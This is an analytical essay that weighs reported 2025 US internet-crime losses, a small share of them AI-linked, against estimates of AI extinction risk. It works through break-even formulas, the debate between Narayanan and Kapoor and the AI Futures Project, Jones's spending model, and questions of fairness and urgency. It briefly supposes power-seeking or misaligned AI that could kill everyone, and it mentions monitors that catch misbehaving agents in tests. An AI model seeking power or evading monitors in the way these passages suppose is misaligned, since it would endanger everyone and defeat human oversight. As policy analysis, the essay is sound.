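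The $20.877 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025 is a deliberate overestimate of AI fraud, since only about 4 per cent of it came from AI-linked complaints. Valuing each life at a round $10 million makes fraud look worse still, because the same loss then corresponds to about 2,100 lives instead of 1,470. Americans would pay about as much to prevent 2,100 deaths as the victims lost, but this doesn't mean that fraud killed 2,100 people.

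If $L$ is the loss, $v$ the value of a statistical life and $N$ the number of people whom extinction would kill, the two harms are equal when the yearly risk of extinction is

$$p^*=\frac{L}{v\,N}$$

Here are the results for 340 million Americans and for the roughly 8.2 billion people alive:

| Losses | Value of a life | Equivalent lives | Equal risk, Americans only | Equal risk, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
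| All internet crime | $10 million | 2,100 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| All internet crime | $14.2 million | 1,470 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| All internet crime | $6.5 million | 3,200 | 1 in 106,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| AI-linked only | $10 million | 89 | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 92 million |

The last column compares fraud losses in the United States with deaths worldwide, which is unfair to people who worry about fraud. If people everywhere lost as much to fraud per head as Americans do, the first row's figure in that column would also be 1 in 160,000.

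By this method, even a tiny risk of extinction can outweigh measured harm. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that might cause civilisation to collapse at 1 in 700,000. Someone who thinks AI is just over four times as likely to kill everyone next year must count that risk as worse than all the internet crime reported in America. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent in a decade comes to about 1 in 95 a year, or 3.6 million expected American deaths annually. Even if his estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk of extinction would still outweigh the measured harm.

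The comparison leaves out future generations, and giving them almost any weight makes extinction look worse. It also leaves out the nonfinancial harms of imitation, such as bad medical advice, flattery, loss of trust, and any deaths that chatbots contributed to. Whether these harms could change the answer depends on the risk of extinction. If the risk is 1 in 95 a year, present harms would have to total about $36 trillion annually to match the expected loss from extinction, which is more than the American economy produces. If it is 1 in 100,000 a year, they would match it with another $13 billion of harm on top of the fraud, or less than $40 per American.

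### Does anyone know the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a probability should rest either on similar past events, such as the car accidents an insurer counts, or on a precise model, such as the rules a poker player uses to calculate the odds. An AI catastrophe has neither, so the published figures are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They think the rest of the calculation is just as shaky, because nobody can reliably estimate what people would lose if governments restricted AI, and restrictions might even make a catastrophe more likely. They also think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

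"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already fixed, so the 2 per cent reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones soon resolved the matter. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, the paper argues, further observation probably won't reduce the uncertainty much, because the future is unpredictable. It treats misalignment like the asteroid because the case for worrying about it depends on assumptions that researchers can test.

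The AI Futures Project denies that forecasts of nuclear war and AI catastrophe differ in this way. Someone who knew the future would put the risk of either at 0 or 100 per cent. Forecasters of both lack facts that could be decisive, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Nuclear forecasters also disagree widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Forecasters could start from a base rate of one nuclear conflict in the past 80 years, but no reasonable forecaster would stick to that rate if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting another.

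The project also argues that neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense, and gives early 2020 as an example. On 3 March that year, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" believed that the world seldom changes quickly, so they thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. Predicting a pandemic meant assuming that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan, and some people treated that unproven assumption as a reason not to prepare. The project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess. It says people should use all the evidence and judgement they have, and shouldn't treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety, even though many scares come to nothing, as the one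 over Halley's Comet did in 1910.

This reply refutes any policy of counting a speculative risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports it. YR4 was speculative in their sense, but the 2 per cent estimate was well founded because astronomers could model its orbit. Nuclear war is not speculative in their sense, though forecasters have very little history to go on. Whether a risk is speculative is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can estimate it, so calling a risk speculative does not strengthen their complaint about the numbers.

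The complaint about the numbers is still mostly right. The nuclear forecasts differ by factors of 2.5 and ten, whereas estimates of AI extinction range from near certainty down to levels that Chevalier compares with asteroids. The project admits that AI is the harder case and calls this a difference of degree. The degree matters here because a forecaster who can only place the yearly risk somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million doesn't know whether it is above 1 in 160,000. The coronavirus comparison can't supply the missing number either, because in March 2020 people had daily case counts and records of earlier pandemics.

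The calculation can include doubt about its assumptions. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 if the theory of power-seeking AI is right, and zero if it is wrong. The risk of extinction then outweighs the fraud as long as the theory has more than about a 1 in 160 chance of being right. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments for the theory fall short of proof, but an unproven theory can easily have a better than 1 in 160 chance of being right.

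However, almost any frightening story would pass the same test. If somebody invents a dozen catastrophes and gives each a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, each one outweighs all reported American internet crime. Nobody can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million by judgement alone. The calculation is therefore useful mainly to people who have reason to think the risk is far above the break-even point, and it shouldn't persuade anyone who merely guessed a small number.

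Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and they support measures that help whichever forecast is right. But they oppose using made-up probabilities to justify drastic restrictions.

### Jones's estimate

A large expected harm does not show how much anyone should spend to prevent it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) addressed that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He began with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. If policymakers value a life at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

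His model needs an assumption about what money can achieve. If a country spends a share $s$ of its GDP every year for $T$ years, the remaining risk is, in effect,

$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the part of it that money could ever remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of that part that one whole year's GDP would remove. His baseline is a 1 per cent risk over ten years, with both $\varphi$ and $\xi$ at one half, and no weight on future generations. These are the results he gives, changing one assumption at a time:

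| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population, each life worth double | 29.5% |

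Jones also ran the model ten million times with random values, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, usually because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. When he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify very large spending, and that in some cases a rational person would prefer not to develop the technology.

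Jones's baseline figure seems too high when converted to dollars. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In his model, that lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, this reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000. The model appears to measure the value of a whole life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as one. If so, 15.8 per cent is the right answer for a risk of 10 per cent over the decade. For a risk of 1 per cent, the best level of spending under the same assumptions would be zero.

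His starting point still holds, because $100,000 per person would be a reasonable price for removing a 1 per cent risk of death. But on his own assumptions about effectiveness, nobody can remove that risk at that price.

### What the money would do

Those assumptions about effectiveness are guesses. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asks what the money would buy, and notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, so their cost goes beyond government spending. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known method is to slow AI down dramatically, and that people won't do it because AI is too valuable. He would rather give more attention to misuse by people, which he expects to become dangerous first.

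Lashkari also mentions that when the odds are unknown, one can plan for the worst probability in the plausible range. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the numbers would then support more spending, not less. But someone equally cautious about the harm restrictions might do would have to plan for the worst case there too.

Asteroid defence shows what a government has paid to reduce a similar risk. Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent up to $3 billion and halved its risk from dangerous asteroids. That is about $750,000 for each American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies over ten years. If each death by extinction counted for only $750,000, the yearly extinction risk needed to match the fraud losses would rise from 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 12,000. But low spending doesn't prove that people value their survival so little. Chevalier suggests that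 they may find small probabilities hard to grasp, and in a 2023 survey 60 per cent of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA.

The useful comparison is how much good the next billion dollars would do against each threat. Suppose a government spent it on defences such as payment checks and cut fraud losses by a tenth. That would save $2.1 billion, equivalent to about 210 lives. To save as many American lives, research on controlling AI would have to reduce the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 1.6 million. That is 0.06 per cent of the risk if the risk is 1 in 1,000, and about 6 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000. A cut of 0.06 per cent sounds easy and one of 6 per cent sounds hard, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research would reduce the risk.

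It is easier to check whether fraud prevention works than whether AI safety research does. A bank that delays suspicious transfers will know within months whether its customers lose less, and can drop the policy if they don't. Researchers can check whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent in a test, but not whether the monitor lowers the risk of extinction, so a bad research programme could continue for years. This is a good reason to expect less from each dollar of safety research and to favour projects with testable intermediate results, but not to assume the research achieves nothing.

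### Who gets hurt

In a sum of losses, $20,000 stolen from a pensioner counts the same as $20,000 stolen from a bank. People who give priority to those least able to bear a loss will count the pensioner's for more. The value of a statistical life raises a similar problem, because it rises with income. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as high as American ones, so a calculation that used local values would treat a European's death as half as bad. (Using the same value for everyone avoids this.)

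Fairness doesn't clearly favour either side. Fraud victims never agreed to bear the risks of a technology that makes money for other people. Neither did the billions who would die in an AI catastrophe, most of whom have no influence over the companies or governments involved. The cost of prevention is also shared unfairly. If one country pays to reduce the risk of extinction, all the others benefit, so each has a reason to let another country pay.

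People also feel a special duty to victims they can identify. The EPA says the value of a statistical life is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and most people would spend far more to rescue a trapped miner. This may be partly sentiment, but it is hard to dismiss entirely. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents know the names of people scammers are about to rob. If the agents kept quiet so that the bureau could save money for alignment research, the intended victims would have a legitimate complaint.

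That duty justifies a minimum of protection, however likely extinction is. It doesn't show that the next billion dollars should go to fraud prevention, because most of next year's fraud victims can't yet be identified. People alive today, however, know they would die if AI killed everyone soon, though they don't know whether it will.

### Which danger is more immediate

If "more immediate" means already doing harm, AI that only imitates intelligence is the more immediate threat, however likely a catastrophe from superintelligence is. This would be true even if AI had added only a few million dollars to fraud losses.

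If the more immediate threat is the one likely to do grave harm soonest, the answer depends on how the risk of extinction changes from year to year, which a ten-year average hides. Hubinger himself considers the risk from current models low. Suppose the risk is 1 in a million in 2027 and grows tenfold every year. Expected American deaths are then 340 in 2027, below the 2,100 in the fraud comparison, and 3,400 in 2028, above it. By the end of 2031 the total risk has reached about 1.1 per cent, close to Jones's baseline. If the rise begins five years later, expected deaths from extinction also exceed the fraud figure five years later. So people who rank imitation first in this sense must be confident that the risk will stay extremely low for years, while people who rank superintelligence first need a reason to expect the risk to rise sooner.

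If the more immediate threat is the one that most needs action now, the two threats should be compared by how much harm delay would do. A government that postpones a fraud programme by a year loses about a year's savings and can start the next year. Postponing work on controlling AI might do almost no harm, if nobody yet knows how to spend the money well, or irreversible harm, if the preparation takes longer than the time left. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they forecast. The AI Futures Project replies that even a crisis 25 or 50 years away can justify cheap precautions, and gives the example of antibiotic resistance, which would be less severe if doctors had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago. That is a good argument for cheap precautions, but it can't justify spending a large share of GDP.

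Research that tests whether the danger is real has the strongest case for funding now, because its results would show whether the expensive measures are necessary. If a government were about to spend 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $290 billion a year, on reducing the risk, a $1 billion study with a 1 in 290 chance of showing that one year of the spending was unnecessary would pay for itself on average. The study would have to give an answer in time, though, and some questions may be unanswerable until developers build the more capable systems that people are worried about.
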